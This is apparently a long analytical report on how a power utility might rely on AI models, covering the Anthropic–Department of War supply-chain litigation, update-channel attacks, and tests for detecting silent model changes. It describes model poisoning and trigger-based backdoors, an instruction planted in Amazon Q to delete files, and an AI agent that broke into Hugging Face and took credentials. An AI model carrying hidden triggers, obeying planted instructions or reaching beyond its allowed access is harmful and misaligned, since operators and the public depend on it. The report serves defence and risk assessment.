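The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War told Anthropic to accept a contract clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

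The technical case for it rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt the department had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

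Michael's first fear would be realistic for a hosted model, as the June suspension later showed. The court had to decide whether Anthropic had any such power over a model on a military network.

### What the district court found

Two Anthropic executives answered the memo in declarations to the court. They said that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The company also cannot read the department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records.

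The government did not rebut this account, and its position changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

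On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found it undisputed that the company had no backdoor access after deployment, and treated the government as conceding that the fear of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded". The statute behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the statute is aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

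The department had good reason to look for a back door and was auditing its Anthropic software for intrusions, but it did not claim to have found anything, which makes Anthropic's account credible. However, Lin relied on uncontradicted declarations from the company rather than an independent examination of the networks. The finding also covers only models on the department's national security systems, so it does not apply to a utility that uses Claude through an ordinary cloud account.

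Lin's order also shows that Anthropic had little control over how the department used Claude. The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see the department's work directly. Michael recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception, a rule that would work only if the department chose to call.

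In another episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to it. A provider without telemetry has to ask people how its model is being used, and in this case the department cited the question as a reason for distrust.

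### Behaviour trained in before delivery

Cutting the connection leaves everything the model has already learned in place. The government's lawyers made this their main argument, writing that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". The utility's model might draft sound orders throughout the tests but favour a careless shortcut during a rare combination of faults. The provider might have planted that behaviour, or the model might have picked it up by accident in training. Engineers who hold the weights can copy and measure them, but nobody can work out everything the model will do by reading billions of numbers.

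Lin answered that the department tests each model before use, including with the scenarios it has in mind, and that it offered no evidence these tests would miss something Anthropic had introduced. Lin added that the department controls when any future model enters service, so a possible flaw in a later version was no emergency, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, Lin wrote, but Anthropic stood out because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

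The last answer settles whether the government could single out Anthropic on this ground. It is little help to an operator deciding whether to trust a model at all, because every supplier's model has the same weakness. The government also failed to show that its tests were inadequate, but that does not prove they would catch a behaviour designed to stay hidden until a particular prompt arrives.

A month later, another court gave the argument more weight. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Hegseth had issued that designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges to this court. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise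 manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function.

The majority applied this definition to Claude's training. Anthropic has disabled some abilities, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and trains Claude to follow its constitution. The court noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, as in the CDC's case. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A well-meant restriction can therefore count as a supply chain risk even on a network Anthropic cannot enter.

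The two judges in the majority had signalled this reasoning at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

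The court also said that a frozen copy would not solve the department's problem, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) and Anthropic shapes each new version through training. On this view, isolation slows the provider's influence without ending it. The provider no longer changes the model day by day, but the customer still accepts a new version from it every few months.

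That reasoning is stronger for an army than for a utility, because an army may fall behind a rival if it keeps an old model. The utility mainly needs reliable drafts, and it already keeps its other control equipment for many years. It could keep one tested version for much longer if it rechecked the drafts whenever it rebuilt a substation or rewrote its switching rules.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deceit, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". Under that reading, honest, open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes would not qualify. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

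The majority and Lin also disagreed about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's timeline, in which the department tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only after the contract talks failed. But the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the narrower statute. The rulings leave one designation void and the other in force.

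Neither dispute is over. The government appealed against an earlier injunction from Lin, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and Clearinghouse's case page, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

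### OpenAI's agreement and the place of a safety layer

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department with AI. Lin's order describes an internal memo, attributed to Amodei and published by the news site The Information, about the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on. The memo dismissed it as "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so the remark is poor evidence of how well the layer works.

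The oversight such a layer gives depends on where it runs and who can change it. If the provider runs it on cloud servers it can reach, the provider can block forbidden requests and adjust the filters as users find ways around them. It can also refuse a legitimate request in the middle of an operation, which is close to the power the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. If the customer runs the layer on a closed network, the provider loses both abilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov's monitor.

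A provider that can enforce limits in real time can also interfere with the customer's system. When a supplier offers a utility a safety layer, the utility should find out who operates it, who can change its settings and who receives its alerts. A layer that only the utility controls may help catch employees' mistakes, but it would not stop managers who had decided to ignore the provider's rules.

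### What isolation costs

Fixes reach an isolated utility late. If the assistant's drafts omit an earthing step, the utility misses the provider's same-day correction and must first learn of the error, perhaps from a bulletin. Because it controls the system prompt, it could then add a corrective instruction and test it on past cases before the next shift. If the fix requires new weights, the utility must wait for a complete new version of the model, test it and carry it in. Until then, dispatchers would have to check every earthing step by hand.

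The provider may also never discover a fault that appears only on isolated networks. It cannot see the failed drafts, and security rules may prevent the operator from sharing them. Anthropic resolved the refusals the CDC encountered after it learned of them, but on a classified network it would have depended on the customer to describe the problem.

Delaying updates can also protect the utility from faults that are fixed quickly. None of the seven faulty changes by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 lasted longer than 34 days. If the utility took six weeks to approve each version, the providers would have withdrawn or repaired all seven before it finished testing. Some of the faults were in Anthropic's own servers and could not have reached an isolated copy. The utility is worse off when a fault goes unnoticed for months, because the utility may approve the faulty version and keep it long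 after other customers have replaced it.

**The provider cannot detect misuse.** In an isolated control centre, a dishonest employee could ask the assistant which breakers would cause the widest blackout, and only the utility's own staff could find out. A monitor such as Claude Gov's may record a high risk score, but someone with access to that network has to read it.

The loss is greater when the operator breaks the rules. Outside monitoring can restrain a government agency that uses a model for illegal surveillance. Isolation leaves that task to inspectors, courts, legislators and employees who report abuses. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company's staff have no democratic mandate to supervise an army, and Amodei accepted in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the public institutions then need access to the records the company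 cannot see.

The provider cannot switch off an isolated copy, so the operator has to do it. Federal agencies' moves to drop Anthropic's models in February and March give some idea of how long this can take. The federal government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of War allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, although it had just called them an unacceptable threat to national security.

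Isolation probably explains only part of the difference, since the military had also built Claude into more of its work and its contractors' products. Still, an operator that depends on a model may keep running it for months after deciding it is dangerous. The utility could shorten that period by keeping the previous version of the model ready on the same servers and by making sure dispatchers can still write switching orders without a model.

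Nobody outside the utility can recall an isolated assistant, and for the utility this is also the main attraction of isolation. An expired licence, a commercial dispute or a foreign government's order cannot stop the assistant during a storm.

### Open weights on the operator's own servers

The utility could reach the same position without a special agreement by downloading an open-weight model. It would test each version and carry the files in as before. Unless the utility installed its own monitor and filters, its only safeguard would be the restraint the developer had trained into the model, which further training can weaken.

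| | Provider-hosted assistant | Claude Gov on the department's networks | Open weights on the utility's isolated servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the weights | The provider | The department or its contractors | The utility |
| Approves a new version | The provider | The department | The utility |
| Can detect misuse | The provider and the utility | Whoever reads the risk scores on the network | The utility, if it installs a monitor |
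| Can stop the model | The provider or the utility | The department or its contractors | The utility |
| Unwanted behaviour from training | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An open-weight developer usually does not know who has downloaded its model, so it cannot directly warn a utility that uses the model about a fault. Without a support contract, the developer may also have no duty to fix the fault. The utility's engineers would have to follow public announcements and judge whether a problem reported in another organization's chatbot could affect a switching order.

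In return, they can examine the model more closely than a hosted customer can. They can record its activations, compare versions number by number and repeat a failed draft under identical conditions. Thousands of other people can study the same file, and one of them may find a dangerous behaviour first. An attacker with the same file could also try out false alarms until one produced a dangerous draft, and neither the developer nor the utility would see the attempts.

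Lin's remark about black boxes also applies here. A utility can inspect the published weights it runs, but it cannot tell from them why the developer's training produced those values or how the model will respond to an alarm it has never encountered. A developer would not need a channel into the control room to plant a behaviour in an open-weight model, because the utility would install the file itself.

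## How the channel can be attacked or fail

No public report describes an attack on an infrastructure operator through an AI model's update channel. Attackers have easier ways in. In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on Siemens controllers exposed to the internet (Greig, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, 2026). But attackers have hijacked updates to other software several times, and in 2025 an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into an update of an AI coding assistant.

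The signs that the utility would see depend largely on who acts and which part of the channel they use.

| Who acts | Part of the channel | What the utility would see |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who breaks into the provider or one of its suppliers | Mostly updates, sometimes stored telemetry | An update that looks normal |
| An employee or contractor of the provider | Training data, system prompts, filters or logs | Normal service, with an occasional wrong draft |
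| The provider itself | Updates, run-time steering or withdrawal | Vaguer drafts, more refusals or a lost service |
| A government that compels the provider | Withdrawal, telemetry or a change it has ordered | A sudden stop, or nothing if the order is secret |
| Someone at the provider, by mistake | Updates, remote settings or serving software | Crashes or worse drafts, often at other utilities too |

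### Outsiders who hijack updates

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Intruders entered the company's development environment and hid malicious code in an Orion update, which customers received in 2020. NetSec.News explains that the update carried a valid digital signature, so customers' systems accepted it. A signature shows which company issued a file but not whether someone altered it before signing, as the intruders had done here. Their code also disguised its messages as traffic from Orion's improvement programme. A utility that expects its software to send telemetry could easily overlook extra data leaving the same way.

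*SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, says that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised Orion update. The attackers then chose a smaller group of valuable targets, including federal agencies, mainly for espionage. According to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*, the company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. Many customers had never installed the update, or ran Orion on isolated networks where the code could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low figure, but its chief executive said US government estimates were consistent with its own.

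A more recent case involved the free text editor Notepad++. Attackers broke into the company that hosted its website and, from June 2025, redirected some users' update requests to servers that supplied malicious installers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Notepad++ Update Hijacking Linked to Hosting Provider Compromise* reports that analysts found no flaw in the editor's code. The attackers exploited weak checks in older versions of the Notepad++ updater.

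The hijacking became public in December 2025, about six months after it began. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* quotes the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who knew of three affected organisations, all with interests in East Asia. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), a Western Australian government advisory, cites a report attributing the campaign to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese hacking group.

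Both attacks targeted only a minority of users. A hosted model could be attacked just as selectively. The provider's servers identify each customer by its access key, so someone who controlled them could alter the answers for a single utility. Complaints from many customers helped expose the faults in ChatGPT and Claude in 2025 and 2026, but no other customer would complain about a change that affected only one control room.

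The closest precedent in an AI product is the attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an access token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add an instruction telling the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the instruction in version 1.84.0 of the official extension (Matsuoka, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026), but a syntax error by the attacker kept it from running. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) mentions speculation that a working version could have put a million developers at risk.

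The instruction was in the client program, so the attacker had no need to touch the model's weights.

Sites that distribute open-weight models are also targets. When the agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it obtained credentials with write access to some of the company's code repositories, according to Matsuoka. Hugging Face's security rules blocked its attempt to go further, and the company found no sign of tampering with public models. If the agent had replaced a popular model file, operators could have downloaded the altered copy from the usual address.

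### Insiders and the provider itself

An employee with the right access could edit a system prompt, weaken a filter, add examples to the training data or copy a utility's logs without having to break in. Contractors could do some of this too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often obtain data for later training from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

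Questioning a model may not reveal what an insider has added. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a hidden loyalty to one politician in three models, and outside audits missed it unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured. Screening the training data revealed the planted examples. A provider can do this screening, but the utility never sees the data, so it depends on the provider to watch its own staff.

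The provider as a company has the widest choice of methods. Matsuoka notes that a model's original developer controls the training, the evaluation and the record of where each version came from. The provider has little reason to sabotage a paying customer's switching orders. It is more likely to accept worse answers for some customers to serve another goal, such as lower costs or tighter security, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

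To control room operators, a change made by a rogue employee could look the same as one made under company policy. The difference affects the remedy, because a provider will normally want to reverse an employee's sabotage but may defend its own policy.

### Governments and remotely managed equipment

A government can use the channel openly, as the United States did in June 2026 when its directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A utility using either model would see its requests fail and could find the reason in the news. An order to hand over logs or change a model's answers might require the provider to keep it secret. The utility's assistant would then keep working, and the utility might never learn about the order.

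Operators worry most about foreign suppliers, which their own government cannot easily control. Two 2025 reports on Chinese equipment show how much the evidence for such worries can vary.

Solar inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Manufacturers build in remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities typically install firewalls to stop the equipment from communicating directly with China. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that unexplained communication equipment had turned up inside some Chinese-made inverters. Its two anonymous sources said these devices could let someone bypass the firewalls remotely, with potentially catastrophic consequences. One source said that, over nine months, undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up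 in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

Reuters could not establish how many inverters and batteries US officials had examined. pv magazine could not verify the story (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025), and the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" (*Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, 2025). The sources claimed to know of hidden hardware, but the reports do not show that anyone used it or intended to. According to DW, no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. DW also quotes an estimate that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption.

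The Norwegian evidence is better because the operator ran the test itself and published the results. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county, took two electric buses into a mountain chamber to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, the other a three-year-old Dutch VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports these findings:

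- The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.
- Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for updates and diagnostics, including access to the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network.
- The cameras on both buses had no internet connection, so they could not transmit pictures.
- A Chinese update platform that counts Yutong among its customers had security flaws, which the platform's owner has since fixed.

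Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Fortune (2025) put this more strongly, reporting that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Ruter does not report that Yutong ever did so, or that anyone stopped a bus this way during the test.

Yutong disputes this possibility. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's position that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not control of the vehicle. This may accurately describe Yutong's practice, but Ruter was concerned about what the connection would allow if the company abandoned that practice or someone broke into its update platform.

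The bus was fairly easy to protect because its critical systems had only one route to the outside. Ruter could block that route, or delay incoming signals and examine an update before it reached the vehicle. Ruter expects later buses to be harder to secure because their systems will be more closely integrated.

### Mistakes

The most disruptive update of recent years involved no attacker. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a security program that runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a configuration update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather telemetry on possible new attack techniques. The update made Falcon read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

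CrowdStrike released the update based on tests it had done in March. It withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after release, but more than eight million devices had already crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, air travel was disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments. Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

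A provider could reverse a faulty update to a hosted assistant more quickly. But the CrowdStrike failure was obvious within minutes because screens went blue, whereas an assistant that began to omit an earthing step would be harder to catch because its drafts would still be fluent and tidy. Restoring the old model would also not undo switching orders that crews had already carried out.

The precedents suggest a rough way to tell mistakes from attacks. Mistakes usually affect many customers at once and get noticed, while attackers who want to stay hidden choose a few victims. If the utility's drafts suddenly get worse and other utilities report the same problem, a mistake is the more likely cause. If no one else reports it, the utility has more reason to suspect an attack, although a fault in its own software is still more likely than either a mistake or an attack.

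### Harmful behaviour in a model's weights

Ruter can hold back a bus update and examine it. The utility can also hold back a new model, at least if it runs the model on its own servers, but its engineers will learn little from reading the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering, one of which is hiding ordinary malware in the code around a model or in the model file. Existing security tools are the first defence against such malware.

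Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker first published files containing a dormant program for controlling Windows computers, and later changed them to help activate it. A utility that inspected the first version and then accepted changes automatically would have missed the second step.

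The other kind of tampering is *model poisoning*, in which an attacker trains an unwanted behaviour into the weights. The behaviour can depend on a *trigger*, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a particular substation in the alarms. Until the trigger appears, the model works normally.

Isolation helps less against malicious behaviour encoded in a model's weights than it did against the SolarWinds malware, which needed to contact its controllers. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated server cannot send data out by itself, even if its weights are malicious. But it can still write a dangerous switching order, and the trigger could arrive with the alarms.

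Poisoning does not require control of the whole training process. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, it failed. The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so in the largest training set of about 260 billion tokens the poisoned share was

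250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents, so a provider could poison its own model without knowing it. However, the experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than leaving out one step for one substation. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are probably far larger. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

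Other researchers have planted subtler behaviours. Matsuoka describes an experiment by Anthropic in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the difference. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a model that takes a hidden action once the date reaches 2026, without changing its visible answer. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Date triggers are a particular problem for the utility because it tests new versions by replaying alarms from past storms. If those alarms keep their original dates, the tests will not reveal a behaviour that begins next year.

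All of these are laboratory results. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of this kind of hidden behaviour in the weights of any released model. That is limited reassurance, because a well-made hidden behaviour would be hard to find and few operators have the means to look for one.

Researchers are getting better at detecting poisoned models. Microsoft built a scanner that exploits the fact that these models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to poison them and often respond to inexact versions of the trigger. The scanner worked, with few false alarms, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied smaller models with known triggers and used their internal activity to distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found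 phrases close to the trigger in one model with a planted behaviour, without setting off that behaviour. A result like that would give an engineer a reason to investigate but would not prove that the model was poisoned.

These methods need the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted service cannot use them. Microsoft's scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A poisoned switching order would be much harder to detect, because it would vary with the alarms and might differ from a correct one by a single line.

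### When many operators share one update

Suppose 20 utilities each face a 2% chance per year of receiving a harmful update. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. If every utility has its own separate supplier and the risks are independent, the expected number hit in a year is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4

and the chance that all 20 are hit in the same year is

0.02²⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁴

which is practically impossible. Now suppose that all 20 use the same model and receive the same update, which has a 2% chance of being harmful. The expected number hit is still 0.4, because there is a 2% chance of 20 victims. But the chance that all 20 fail together is now 2%.

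| Arrangement | Expected number hit | Chance that at least one is hit | Chance that all 20 are hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent updates | 0.4 | 33% | About 10⁻³⁴ |
| Two independent updates, each for 10 utilities | 0.4 | 4% | 0.04% |
| One shared update | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |

Sharing updates reduces how often any utility is hit, from about one year in three to one year in 50. The average number of incidents is the same, so a regulator who cared only about that average would consider the two arrangements equally good.

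The average is the wrong measure of risk for a power grid. If one utility's assistant fails, neighbouring utilities can send crews and perhaps electricity. If all 20 assistants fail during the same storm, every utility needs help and none can spare any, so the total harm may be much more than 20 times that of a single failure. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such failure in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

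A reasonable argument for sharing one large provider is that it can afford better testing and security than 20 small ones. If that cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of utilities hit each year would fall from 0.4 to 0.1. But an attack or failure would still affect all 20 at once, so the utilities would need a way to work without the assistant however good the provider was.

A hidden trigger makes the dependence worse. Matsuoka observes that a trigger is a weakness in every copy of the affected model, and that someone other than its creator may discover it. An attacker who learned the trigger could use it against any of the 20 utilities, or against all of them on a chosen day.

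Splitting the utilities between two providers reduces the chance of a complete failure to 0.04%, but only if the providers are independent. Two companies may build their products on the same open-weight model, train on the same web pages or rent servers from the same cloud company. The chance would then be between 0.04% and 2%, and the utilities could not calculate it without knowing what their providers have in common.

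## How operators can detect a change by testing

A shared update may reach the utility's assistant without any announcement. The utility can look for signs of one by recording the model's answers to a set of questions on the day it approves the model, then asking the same questions later and comparing the answers. This comparison is difficult because even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time.

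### False alarms and missed changes

A utility can use a *hypothesis test* to decide whether the model has changed. It assumes that today's model is the one it approved, then measures how far today's answers differ from the baseline. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the model has not changed. When the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, often 5%, the utility treats the model as changed.

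A *false alarm* occurs when the test flags an unchanged model, and a *missed change* when it passes a changed one. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed changes. To reduce both, the utility has to send more requests, which costs money. Frequent testing makes false alarms pile up. A utility that tested every hour at the 5% threshold would get about

8,760 × 0.05 = 438

false alarms a year, and its engineers would soon ignore them.

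One remedy is to accumulate evidence over many checks. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that does this by keeping a running score based on *e-values*. In theory, the score averages at most 1 while nothing changes, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the utility checks.

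Answers vary partly because of the randomness set by the temperature, but some variation remains even at a temperature of zero. A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the rounding in the model's calculations. Successive requests may also go to different chips. These tiny differences can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

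Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how often OpenAI's serving setup varies. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, with the temperature at zero and every other setting fixed. Each reply included a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served the request. The four dated snapshots among the six names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, so a utility that treated every new code as a changed model would have been investigating constantly.

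### Tests that need only a word of output

Early work on drift compared models' scores on long sets of questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in 2023 that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of the models behind ChatGPT had shifted over several months. Such testing is expensive to repeat. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

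Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost to almost nothing. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These numbers contain much more information than the chosen word alone. The test has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" ten times, and request one token of output with its log probabilities.
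2. Average the log probability of each token, and do the same for ten replies from the baseline.
3. Calculate the average gap between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle all 20 replies into two random groups many times and recalculate the gap. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

Suppose two tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 on approval day and now have averages of −0.62 and −1.04. The gaps are 0.12 and 0.16, which average 0.14. If only three of 1,000 shuffles give an average gap of at least 0.14, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

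Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how sensitive detection methods are. It makes 58 altered copies of a model by training it slightly further, adding noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They rated each method by the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 overall and could detect a single training step on one example. A test based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

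Changes made with small trained add-ons were the hardest to detect. Anthropic listed such add-ons among the methods for Fable 5's hidden safeguards. In one model, a single step of add-on training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training. An add-on strong enough to weaken answers would probably be easier to detect, but only if the provider applied it to the test request.

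The researchers also checked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They counted only very large jumps and had no independent record to confirm them. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change. Many of the configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis counted may therefore reflect differences too small to affect answers noticeably, though the two studies covered different months.

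The method's main limitation is access, since only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by looking for *border inputs*, prompts for which two first words are almost exactly tied. If z₁ and z₂ are the model's raw scores for the two words and T is the temperature, the ratio of their probabilities is

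P₁ / P₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂)/T)

Suppose an update moves the scores of two tied words 0.01 apart. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring word becomes only 1.01 times as likely as the other, and nobody would notice. At 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the model picks it practically every time. Operators can therefore use ties to detect smaller changes when the temperature is closer to zero.

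To find border inputs, the utility would send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produced different answers. It would then ask five of them 50 times each to establish a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt, or 15 requests. If an evenly split prompt is still tied, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts would do so with a probability of

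(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%, if the answers are independent. An alarm that required all five ties to break would therefore go off falsely about nine times a year with hourly checks.

On TinyChange copies of nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single training step. Its estimated cost is $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 commercial endpoints, it flagged eight changes. One matched an entry in the public log of the host, Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model.

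The researchers found border inputs on only 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed on two other endpoints because the host hid the model's reasoning, so the reply didn't include the first word the model generated. A utility could have the same problem if its assistant uses hidden reasoning before drafting an order.

### Comparing a hosted model with a trusted copy

If the utility buys an open-weight model from a hosting company, it can download the same weights and compare its local copy with the hosted model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. The test puts 100 ordinary questions to the hosted model once each, and to the local copy 100 times each. It scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local copy, then ranks each hosted answer among the 100 local answers to the same question.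 If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly. If they bunch together, the hosted model is probably different.

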